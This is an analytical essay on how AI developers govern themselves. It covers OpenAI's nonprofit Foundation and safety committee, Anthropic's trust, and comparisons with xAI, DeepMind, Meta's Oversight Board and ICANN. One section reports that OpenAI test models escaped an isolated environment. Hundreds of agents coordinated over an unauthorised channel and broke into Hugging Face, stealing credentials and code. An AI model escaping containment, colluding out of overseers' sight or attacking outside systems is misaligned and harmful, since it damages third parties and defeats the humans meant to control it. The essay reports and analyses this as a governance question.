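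The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the committee's authority in the most detail. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can stop a release or require the company to reduce a risk, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

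Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee. He cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings, and the company must give him the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they are told about AI safety. If the company released a model against the committee's orders, the Foundation could replace the company's directors and presumably sue over the contract. But if the committee approved a dangerous model, an attorney general would have to show that its members had neglected their duty, which is much harder to prove than a broken contract.

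Two secret documents would show exactly how far the committee's authority goes: the contract and the resolution of 15 September 2024 in which the nonprofit's board gave the committee its powers.

### Who can change the terms?

The Foundation's board could voluntarily give up its control of the company. Under the memorandum, the board alone decides whether to part with the Class N stock, but the states must be notified first if that would mean a change of control.

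| Term | Who can change it | What California must receive |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's right to appoint directors | The company, with the Foundation's consent | 21 days' written notice |
| Control of the company | The Foundation must consent to a change | 21 days' written notice |
| The company's mission | The company, with the Foundation's consent | 21 days' written notice |
| The mission-only rule on safety | The company, with the Foundation's consent | No notice period specified, but the memorandum requires the rule |
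| The safety committee's authority | The Foundation's board, within the limits of the memorandum | Advance notice of material changes, with no minimum period |
| The contract giving the committee its approval right | The company and the Foundation | A prompt copy of any material amendment |
| Headquarters in California | The Foundation must consent to a move | 21 days' written notice |
| The memorandum itself | The Foundation and California's attorney general together | The attorney general's written consent |

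Delaware's terms are similar, except on moving the headquarters. The state is to receive advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and Not For Private Gain reports that the notice period is 21 days there too.

An attorney general who receives notice has three weeks to study a proposal and ask a court to block it, but cannot veto it. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and a notice that leaves out required information does not count as filed. Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot end the agreement by itself, so it cannot drop its commitments once the public loses interest.

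The contract with the safety committee has the weakest protection. The parties to it could narrow its definition of safety and send California a copy afterward. The attorney general could still object that the new version violated the memorandum, but a dangerous model might already be in use by then.

Some promises in the memorandum are also less demanding than they seem. For example, the company must publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its legal charter. The OpenAI Charter includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain welcomed the survival of this promise, but pointed out that it would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

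The fixed mission is a firmer protection because it follows the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI cannot change it by editing a tax form, which is how it dropped the word "safely".

### One set of directors for two boards

Most of these safeguards depend on the Foundation and the company making decisions separately. For example, the Foundation must approve any change the company wants to make to its mission. But mostly the same people would vote for both, much as the Oversight Board's managers and trustees can approve their own decision to remove a member.

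OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success moving together. This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing, while an isolated nonprofit board might learn of a problem only when the company chose to report it. But Kolter's position shows another way to keep the nonprofit informed, since he can attend those meetings without owing a duty to the company's investors.

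The states required at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that he was still the only one in September. OpenAI had added two directors in July, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, but each joined both boards. OpenAI could meet the deadline without recruiting anyone by moving a sitting director off the company's board, which would leave eight of the nonprofit's ten directors on both.

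Most of the company's directors must also be independent of management. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board meets the simplest version of that test. But Not For Private Gain counted six Foundation directors, including Altman, with business ties to OpenAI or its market. Vélez and Vince run companies that buy OpenAI's products, and so does D'Angelo, who heads the question-and-answer site Quora. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a firm that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

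None of these ties proves that a director has put business first, and a customer may know the product well enough to ask good questions. But the company's own board decides whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgment. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, and the company's chief compliance officer helps give that training.

### The first year

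The best evidence that the committee uses its authority is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in a lawsuit Musk brought. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions or requests for data had held up releases on many other occasions. He said the company had not resisted.

This is more than Anthropic's trustees are publicly known to have done. How much more is hard to tell, because Kolter's account omits the models, the dangers and the length of the delays. Those details matter because a company that accepts a week's delay for another test might still fight an order to cancel its most important product.

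Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated five as kept and presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more, mainly because it had seen no sign otherwise. It judged three potentially broken and one partly kept, and was uncertain about another. The last two, on the second Foundation-only director and the first annual public report, were not yet due. The eight presumptions show how little the public can check. Because the campaign's members are committed critics of the restructuring, their finding that five commitments were kept is more persuasive.

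One of the three possible breaches concerns money and staff. The Foundation had no chief executive, had hired its first full-time employees only in March, and had no publicly known staff to help its part-time directors oversee the company. Yet the company must provide, without charge, the resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The Foundation's directors therefore bear much of the blame if the safety committee lacks help.

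The Foundation has been more visible as a donor. It has pledged $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks, and in March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Taylor testified at the same trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been giving a considered view of the Foundation's role. The description is still odd, because the Foundation, which he chairs, can stop the company's releases.

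#### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have. Around 700 of them joined the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible.

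One warning had come on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. Another came on 4 July, when agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed testing three days later, without running the monitors that read the models' reasoning.

The committee's power to stop a release could not have prevented this, because the models had not been released. Its authority over how OpenAI develops models could have, if somebody had told the committee about the warnings. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone did. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, which is sensible but too late to prevent what happened.

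*Not For Private Gain* also treats the attack as a possible breach of the mission-only rule. That inference goes too far on the known facts. Staff can make a terrible safety decision without thinking about profit, and the rule covers which interests directors consider, not how competent they must be. Evidence that OpenAI resumed the tests to protect a launch date would make a much stronger case for a breach.

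#### Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each requires, but it had no safeguards ready for "critical" abilities, because OpenAI planned to write those before a model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might already have critical hacking abilities. It paused some of its training and testing while it improved security, and promised to update the framework.

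OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, so the document did not mention the committee's negotiated power to stop a model that was within the risk limits. In May 2026, the company published a narrower framework to comply with Californian and European rules. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of the narrower framework.

By early September OpenAI had designated Astra's hacking abilities as critical, restarted its largest training run and announced that it would release Astra "soon", but it had still not updated the framework. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising safeguards, such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access, that the framework was supposed to set out in advance.

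The August pause is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes slow down for safety. It is weaker evidence of the Foundation's control, because managers don't need an order to suspend work that falls short of the company's own security standards. The committee matters most when managers want to release a model that meets those standards and the committee still says no.

### Is the control only nominal?

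When the deal closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had already argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit business since at least November 2023.

Weissman's claim was too strong even when he made it, because the board had already tried to impose its values by dismissing Altman. That attempt failed, which supports his broader point more than his exact words. Kolter's testimony gives a more direct answer, but two delays of unknown importance do not show that the Foundation would win a serious conflict.

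Not For Private Gain raises the suspicion that, if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company, their special powers mainly protect them from its large shareholders. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. Anthropic's founders make a similar argument for their own special share. Protection from a hostile buyer can help the mission, but it also helps the people already in charge.

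Fried and Reiter take almost the opposite view. They think the restructuring left the directors' power largely intact, since the same self-appointed people still control the company and investors cannot replace them. The mission-only rule even requires directors to ignore investors on safety. Fried and Reiter worry that directors could again use this power recklessly.

The directors have the legal power to stop a release or replace the company's leaders, but the documents don't guarantee that they will be willing to use it. Since 2023, they have also known that employees and investors may make a decision impossible to carry out. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry", which is defensible if only legal powers are considered.

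The attorneys general of Delaware and California make OpenAI's mission enforceable. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". Both states can intervene if the Foundation appoints directors who undermine the mission, keeps such directors in office, or lets the safety committee approve dangerous models for commercial reasons. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office twice a year, and the company's executives must be available every quarter.

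These officials can easily check whether a second director has left the company's board. They will find it much harder to judge whether the committee ignored commercial pressure when it approved a model, unless its members write down their reasons at the time. Not For Private Gain asked the states to require such records for important decisions. This modest change would be more useful than another promise to put safety first.

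Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose himself. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit, alleging that they had breached OpenAI's founding agreement. He dropped the case that June and filed a similar one in August, which was on trial in federal court in California in May 2026. Musk has his own AI company, so he is not a neutral enforcer of OpenAI's mission. But Kolter and Taylor testified under oath at the trial, and the public learned more about the safety committee from their testimony than from anything OpenAI had published.

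### The planned listing

According to *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to list its shares. In August its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. When the restructuring closed, Altman had said that OpenAI would probably need to list to pay for more powerful models.

Going public would not automatically end the Foundation's control, because its right to appoint OpenAI's directors comes from its Class N stock. The company would need the Foundation's approval to weaken that right, and both states would get 21 days' notice. A listing is more likely to weaken the Foundation's control indirectly, through pressure from investors and employees. Once OpenAI had a daily share price, its directors would know within hours how investors had reacted to a delayed model, and employees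 could see how much money the delay had cost them. Employees who threatened to leave in 2023 over Sam Altman's dismissal might react as strongly to a delay that halved their savings.

Public investors would also need to know how the safety committee can affect the company's revenue. As with Anthropic's trust agreement, the company's application to list its shares may give outsiders their first chance to read the committee's contract and learn how the company interprets "safety and security".

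## What have other AI developers tried or declined?

Among the leading AI developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly given a separate body the power to choose most or all of their directors. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure and did not get one. Elon Musk's xAI adopted public benefit status and dropped it about a year later. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, both started by former OpenAI leaders, set up no guardian body.

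| What the company gave up | Who did so |
|---|---|
| Nothing that binds it | Meta and Google in their AI work today, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Alibaba and, as far as the public knows, Safe Superintelligence |
| Its free choice of purpose | xAI from 2023 to 2024, Thinking Machines |
| A hearing for outside advisers | DeepMind's health business from 2016 to 2018, Google for nine days in 2019 |
| Control over most or all directors | Anthropic, OpenAI |

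### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London research lab, in 2014. The founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board as part of the sale. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that a confidential agreement gave this board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google never named the board's members or published the agreement, so outsiders could not tell who would have had that control or whether Google could change the terms.

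DeepMind's founders also wanted a new legal structure, and by 2017 they had reportedly told staff that they planned to separate from Google. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofits use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, according to an article from The Verge copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Google ended the talks in April 2021, at least four years after they began. An ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Both accounts rely on a *Wall Street Journal* report that drew on unnamed sources.

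Google had a reasonable case for refusing the founders' request for independence. It had paid for DeepMind's large losses for years, and a nonprofit structure might have kept it from earning the money back. Because Google already owned DeepMind, the founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, the founder who had led Google DeepMind throughout, stepped down as chief executive and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He also became chief scientist of Google's parent, Alphabet. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that the company had been moving reporting lines away from him for some time. Google denied that power was shifting to its California headquarters and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Even if it does, Google can withdraw that autonomy without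 asking a trust, a foundation or anyone else outside the company.

### Outside advice at Google

DeepMind's health business, which worked with British hospitals, had a panel of unpaid independent reviewers from 2016. The panel published yearly reports, some critical. In November 2018 Google announced that it was taking over the health team, and the panel ended because DeepMind thought it unsuited to a global business.

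On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year and advise on questions such as facial recognition. The members included a philosopher, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James over her statements on transgender people and immigration, and another member declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

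Google had picked every member of the council and could end it by updating a blog post, so less divisive members might have saved it only for a while. Meta created the Oversight Board's irrevocable trust six months later, and could not have closed its board that quickly.

The council's advice would not have bound Google anyway. The investment firm Variant's *AI Governance* argues that a mission body needs the right to block specific actions, because directors who only have to consult it before releasing a model can listen and go ahead regardless. This is correct when there is a serious conflict. On routine matters, an advisory body that lasts long enough to give advice can still accomplish a good deal, as the Oversight Board has with its recommendations to Meta.

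### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", which almost any useful product could satisfy. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its impact every year and publish a report.

xAI ended this status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At the time Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission. Few people noticed the change. A year later Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies with public benefit status.

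The timing was embarrassing, but xAI did not lose much by giving up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that some scholars find the PBC form nearly redundant because courts seldom second-guess a careful business decision by directors with no conflict of interest. Even an ordinary company's board can therefore consider the public interest. The yearly report was probably the part of xAI's commitment most useful to outsiders.

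xAI bought Musk's social media company, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX then prepared to list its shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's share of the vote after the offering at about 82.4%. His Class B shares have ten votes each and also elect a majority of the directors in a separate vote. Anthropic uses much the same legal tool, and Lichtenberg lists Musk among those whose ideas it borrowed. The difference is that Anthropic's trust has no financial stake in the company, while Musk is SpaceX's founder, chief executive and chairman.

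SpaceX shareholders other than Musk have very little recourse. According to *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* (Ervine, 2026), only a vote of the Class B holders can remove Musk from his posts, and he controls that class. Shareholders need 3% of the stock to sue on the company's behalf. SpaceX planned to sell $75 billion of shares in the offering. Buying 3% of those shares would cost $2.25 billion, and 3% of the whole company would cost far more. At Anthropic, $2 million of stock is enough to sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit.

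SpaceX ties Musk's pay to its mission. In January 2026 it awarded him a billion shares that vest only if the company reaches certain market values and a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars. The award rewards him for pursuing SpaceX's mission but gives nobody else any power to hold him to it. It also adds to his control, because he can vote the shares before they vest.

The public has also had trouble learning about the AI business. SOC Investment Group, which speaks for some shareholders, complained that the listing documents left out the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026). The business, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law violates its freedom of speech, as Transformer's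 *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports.

Musk's AI business may soon change hands again. In early December 2026, SpaceX and Tesla were still working out terms for a possible combination. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) notes that a deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares.

### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

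Ilya Sutskever was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was interim chief executive for the first two days of the crisis. Each later left and founded a company. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, cites Fried and Reiter's observation that neither company had adopted a guardian structure as of June 2026. Neither is publicly known to have adopted one since, though a private company could do so without announcing it.

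Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, tried a different kind of protection when it started in June 2024. It said it would build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and that this would insulate its work from short-term commercial pressure. The plan offers some protection, because a company with nothing to sell has no launch dates to meet. But it depends on investors' patience, and the founders can change it whenever they like. Safe Superintelligence has published no charter or shareholder agreement that would show otherwise.

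Murati's company, Thinking Machines, is a public benefit corporation, eWeek reported. She also reportedly obtained more control than most founders have. Fortune (2025) discussed reports that her board vote would outweigh all the other directors' votes combined, and that the founding team's shares would each carry 100 times as many votes as an ordinary share. A team that owned 1% of the company would then have 100 votes for every 99 held by everyone else.

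The investor Nnamdi Okike objected that a founder who wins every board vote leaves the other directors with no real say in major decisions, such as when to sell the company. Founder control also weakens a company's public benefit status, because Delaware law lets a simple majority of the shareholders' votes end it. Founders who hold a majority could therefore drop the status, as xAI did.

### Founder control at Meta, Google and Alibaba

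Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet. The founders' shares at both companies carry ten votes each. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed one vote per share, but the founders have had enough votes to defeat these proposals. The founders can also elect the directors, so they ultimately decide who runs the companies' AI work.

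No outside body has a vote on that work. The Oversight Board cannot delay the release of a Meta model or see the tests Meta ran on it. Google has not replaced its 2019 council with any body that has power over its directors or releases.

Founder control can protect long-term projects from impatient investors. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian, 2026) credits it with letting Alphabet's founders make decade-long bets that paid off, but also lists other companies where it entrenched failure. Google's years of funding for DeepMind are arguably one of Alphabet's successful bets. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales in which takeover threats push public companies to drop their social commitments. A founder can resist this pressure by keeping extra votes or by creating a board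 like a charitable foundation's, but extra votes leave the public relying on the founder's intentions.

Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, combines features of both. Since it listed in New York in 2014, the Alibaba Partnership has had the right to nominate a majority of its directors. Existing partners elect new ones. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can install someone else until the next annual meeting, and changing these rules takes 95% of the votes cast at a shareholder meeting. Anthropic's trust also chooses its own members and most of the company's directors, and investors can end it with 85%. But Alibaba's partners are mostly its own senior managers and must own its stock, so its rules protect management.

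### How much can so few cases show?

Gioino counts only three companies that have let people charged with protecting the mission override investors. The first was Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the contract of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts followed, several American states sold Unilever investments, and Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the next few months. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

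That reversal is good evidence that guardians can defeat their own purpose. The fall in market value is weaker evidence of what the guardians cost investors, because Unilever's shares also dropped in January 2022 after news of its unpopular bid for a consumer health business.

The count of three also depends on a narrow definition. Foundations control many large European companies, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that research has found such firms relatively profitable. They seem to resist commercial pressure better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers. These foundations are better evidence on long-lived guardians than one ice cream company, but they usually own a large part of the business, so they resemble OpenAI's foundation more than Anthropic's trust.

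The AI cases are few and closely related. Musk co-founded OpenAI, and former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. These founders were reacting to much the same history, so their choices are not independent judgments about guardian bodies. OpenAI did not really choose its structure. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI started as a nonprofit and adapted as well as it could when it needed money, whereas Anthropic could have picked any structure and chose the one it has.

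Anthropic raised billions of dollars and sold shares to the public with its trust in place, so some investors will accept one. But nobody can tell from these companies whether guardians make AI safer, because Anthropic and OpenAI differ from their rivals in staff, money and products as well as in governance. A founder's refusal is also hard to interpret, since the founder may doubt that a guardian would work or may simply want to keep control. Fried thinks somebody might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years, but the decisions it was meant to improve may already have been made by then.

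## Which protections against founders did AI firms copy, weaken or leave out?

Anthropic used the same kind of Delaware trust as Meta, and one of the same advisers, but gave the trust votes instead of money. Anthropic has less control over the appointment of its trustees than Meta has over the appointment of the Oversight Board's trustees, but Anthropic's trustees are less protected against rule changes. OpenAI's nonprofit is four years older than the Oversight Board, so it cannot have been modeled on it. Neither AI company adopted ICANN's main protection, which lets groups outside the corporation choose and dismiss its directors.

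### Did Anthropic borrow from the Oversight Board?

The best evidence of borrowing is that Noah Feldman, a professor of constitutional law, worked on both Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He "conceived and architected" the Board as a consultant to Facebook, according to his Harvard Law School faculty profile, *Noah Feldman*. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic thanks Feldman and Seth Berman, of the same consultancy, for helping to design the trust and look for weaknesses in it. TIME reported in 2024 that Feldman advised Anthropic during the earliest stages of that work.

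Anthropic therefore knew about the Oversight Board when it designed its trust. It is less clear which features, if any, it took from the Board. Feldman told TIME that, to his knowledge, nothing exactly like Anthropic's arrangement had been tried before, so he probably did not see it as a copy of his own earlier work on the Board.

In a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who drafted the trust compared trustees who choose their successors to the directors of a hospital. Hospital boards chose their own successors long before social media existed. Neither the lawyers nor Anthropic mentioned the Oversight Board in their 2023 accounts of the trust.

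Facebook and Anthropic both relied on section 3556 of Delaware law. This is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because a lawyer with Anthropic's problem could easily have found that section without help. Anthropic wanted a trust that served a purpose, had no named beneficiaries and could last indefinitely. Delaware allows such trusts, and both companies were already incorporated there. Facebook had at least shown that a large technology company could use the statute this way.

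The dates also suggest that Anthropic had the central idea before it settled on the legal form. Its first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic spent those two years improving the legal structure, and the committee became the trust. Meta has nothing like a committee that elects the company's directors. If Anthropic borrowed from the Oversight Board, it more likely took the trust form than the power to elect directors.

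OpenAI's influence on Anthropic is better documented. Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter before he co-founded Anthropic, according to TIME. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, worried investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. But Anthropic had announced its trust two months earlier, so Altman's dismissal could not have influenced the trust's original design.

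Anthropic clearly took from Meta a share structure that protects founders rather than restraining them. Lichtenberg traces the 2026 structure to Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the New York Times. At the Times, a family trust holds most of the shares that elect about 70% of the directors. That arrangement is closer to Anthropic's Class T share than anything in the Oversight Board's documents, though the Times trust serves a family. Shares with unequal votes are also common now. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares.

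### Did anyone borrow from ICANN?

Cherine Chalaby, a trustee of the Oversight Board, used to chair ICANN's board, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. He left in 2019 after nine years as a director, the longest ICANN's bylaws allow, according to The Org's *Cherine Chalaby*.

Members of the Oversight Board may also serve for at most nine years. Chalaby did not introduce this rule, which predates his arrival. Thomas and colleagues described it when the only trustee of Facebook's trust was the trust company that looked after its money. Limits of this length are common on boards anyway.

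Chalaby had also led a board that its community could dismiss. Meta presumably wanted his experience of running an unusual institution, but the Oversight Board has no similar dismissal rule.

Other connections are even weaker. Robert Post, another of the Board's trustees, is a former dean of Yale Law School, where one of Anthropic's trust lawyers teaches. Stephen Neal, who chairs the trustees, is a director of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers. Prominent lawyers and directors tend to hold several such posts, so such overlaps would occur even if nobody had copied anything.

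No comparable link between ICANN and either AI developer is publicly known. OpenAI's Foundation and ICANN are both nonprofits with a public purpose that an attorney general can enforce, but ordinary nonprofit law is enough to explain the similarity.

Two essays treat the Oversight Board's lessons as ones AI companies have yet to learn. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* credits Anthropic with doing more than many of its peers, but calls for published decisions that others can criticize. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, whose author spent four years on the Board, asks for outside oversight of the principles Anthropic has written for its Claude models. The essays suggest that Anthropic did not recognizably copy the Board, though they cannot establish where its design came from.

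### How well is each body protected from its founders?

The table compares how independent each body is from its founders. "Copied" means that an AI company gives roughly the same protection as Meta gives the Oversight Board's trustees, whether or not it got the idea from Meta. "Strengthened" and "weakened" also refer to the protection, so reserving fewer votes for the founders counts as strengthening it.

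The Oversight Board's trustees are a fairer comparison for Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Foundation directors than the Board's members are, because all three groups stand between a company and the people who make its decisions. The members are better protected from Meta than the trustees are. For example, Carozza and San Martín announced in *Oversight Board Leadership Update* that Khaled Mansour had become a co-chair after his fellow members selected him and the trustees appointed him.

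| | Oversight Board's trustees | ICANN's board | Anthropic's trustees | OpenAI Foundation's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First appointments | Meta chose them | ICANN's founders recruited them | Copied: Anthropic's board chose them | Weakened: founders took seats themselves |
| Later appointments | Meta chooses | Stakeholder groups and a nominating committee choose | Strengthened: sitting trustees choose, after consulting Anthropic | Copied: sitting directors choose, and nearly all are also company directors |
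| Length of term | Two years, then three at a time, with no limit | Three years, up to three terms in a row | Weakened: one year at a time, with no limit | Absent: no publicly known limit |
| Removal | Meta can make a trustee resign around the end of a term | The community, or three quarters of the directors | Strengthened: the other trustees can decline to renew a term | Strengthened: the other directors decide |
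| Source of money | Meta's payments into an irrevocable trust | Fees from the domain name industry | Absent: no known endowment | Strengthened: a stake in OpenAI worth about $190 billion |
| Power to change the rules | Trustees, with Meta's consent | The board, with the community's approval for fundamental bylaws | Weakened: 85% of common stockholders can end the trust | Strengthened: the Foundation must consent, and two states get notice |
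| Votes the founders keep | Zuckerberg has a majority at Meta | None | Strengthened: 50.1% on general matters, but only three of seven directors | Strengthened: no known special votes, and Altman has one seat on each board |

Several of these marks are close calls.

#### Appointments

The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, but they get a lower mark because nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. When they fill a Foundation seat, they are choosing one of their own overseers, much as Meta does when it picks a trustee. Altman has only one vote in ten, though, so a reader who worries mainly about him could fairly say OpenAI strengthened this protection.

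Anthropic's mark also needs a caveat. In October 2026, loops noticed that the trust had signed an unpublished "Voting Agreement", which might have restricted its choice of directors. If it did, the trustees were less free to choose directors than their formal right to elect them suggests.

ICANN has the best protection on appointments of the group because no single person or company controls the bodies that choose its directors. Its users' committee held an election for its seat on the board in early 2026, according to ICANN's *At-Large Board Member Selection Home*, and a nominating committee selected the present chair, Tripti Sinha, according to ICANN's *Board of Directors*. ICANN's managers made neither choice. Both AI companies left this protection out, though it would limit founders' control even if the bodies represented the public poorly.

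#### Terms and removal

Short terms usually make people easier to pressure, because whoever renews the term can threaten not to. At Anthropic, the other trustees vote on renewal, so a founder who wanted to remove a trustee would have to persuade that trustee's colleagues. Protection against removal therefore counts as strengthened. The term length counts as weakened because a founder could try this every year and, with only four trustees in office, would have few people to persuade. Meta doesn't need to persuade anyone, but it may have to wait up to three years for a member's term to end.

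Meta's own trustees seem to have lost some protection against removal. Thomas and colleagues reported that trustees would generally serve five-year terms, but under the amended agreement Meta can tell a trustee to resign after two years. The Oversight Board Trust's August 2023 deed did not change that clause, so Meta and the trustees probably changed it in one of their three 2020 amendments. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have found a weaker model in 2023 than the one Facebook first announced.

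#### The rules

Nobody can force a change on the Oversight Board's trustees. Meta can block an amendment but cannot impose one, and its shareholders have no vote. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can end the trust even if every trustee objects. When TIME asked whether Amazon and Google could use this power, Israel said they could not, because neither held voting shares. His answer did not cover the founders.

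OpenAI's rating depends heavily on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because the boards of the Foundation and the company overlap so much. A founder who wants to weaken the Foundation has to deal with these two officials, whom neither the company nor its investors can remove.

#### The founders' votes

Zuckerberg's shares can elect every director of Meta, while the Class F share gives Anthropic's founders only three of seven, which is an improvement. But the founders have more power than they had before Anthropic listed its shares. Until then, common shareholders elected two directors and the holders of voting preferred stock elected one, according to loops. The founders' company now controls all three seats, having gained one from the investors and none from the trust.

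Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters article copied in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). This may well be true, but if Anthropic could be sure it would stay true, it would have had little reason to create a trust that can outvote the founders.

### Do the AI devices reach further but last less long?

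On the whole, the AI companies gave away more power than Meta did. That power is often no easier for them to take back than it is for Meta, although the table suggests otherwise.

A body that elects directors has far wider reach than one that rules on individual posts, as Meta's Oversight Board does, because directors can deal with anything a company does. Its power is also less direct. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that Anthropic's trust can stop the company's decisions, but it could do so only through the directors it elected.

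Those directors might not cooperate. Israel told TIME that they also owe duties to Anthropic's stockholders, so they probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board did when it dismissed Altman. The Oversight Board's rulings on posts, by contrast, bind Meta without any director's agreement. OpenAI's Foundation has both kinds of power, because it appoints the company's directors and its safety committee can stop a release.

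Permanent funding is a separate question from permanent control. Meta can't take back the money it gave the Oversight Board, but the Board spends it. According to Computer Weekly's *Facebook announces oversight board members*, Facebook's first $130 million was supposed to last at least six years, so it was likely to run out around the middle of the 2020s unless Meta paid again.

Anthropic's trust can elect directors repeatedly until somebody takes that power away, because its Class T share has no expiry date.

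This makes a large practical difference if a company loses interest in being overseen. The Oversight Board eventually closes if Meta does nothing, while Anthropic's trust continues unless stockholders act to end it. Meta's managers can quietly skip a payment and blame the budget, whereas Anthropic's founders would have to campaign for an 85% vote in a listed company, probably with heavy press coverage. On this measure, the trust's control is likely to last longer than Meta's funding, even though only Meta's grant is irrevocable.

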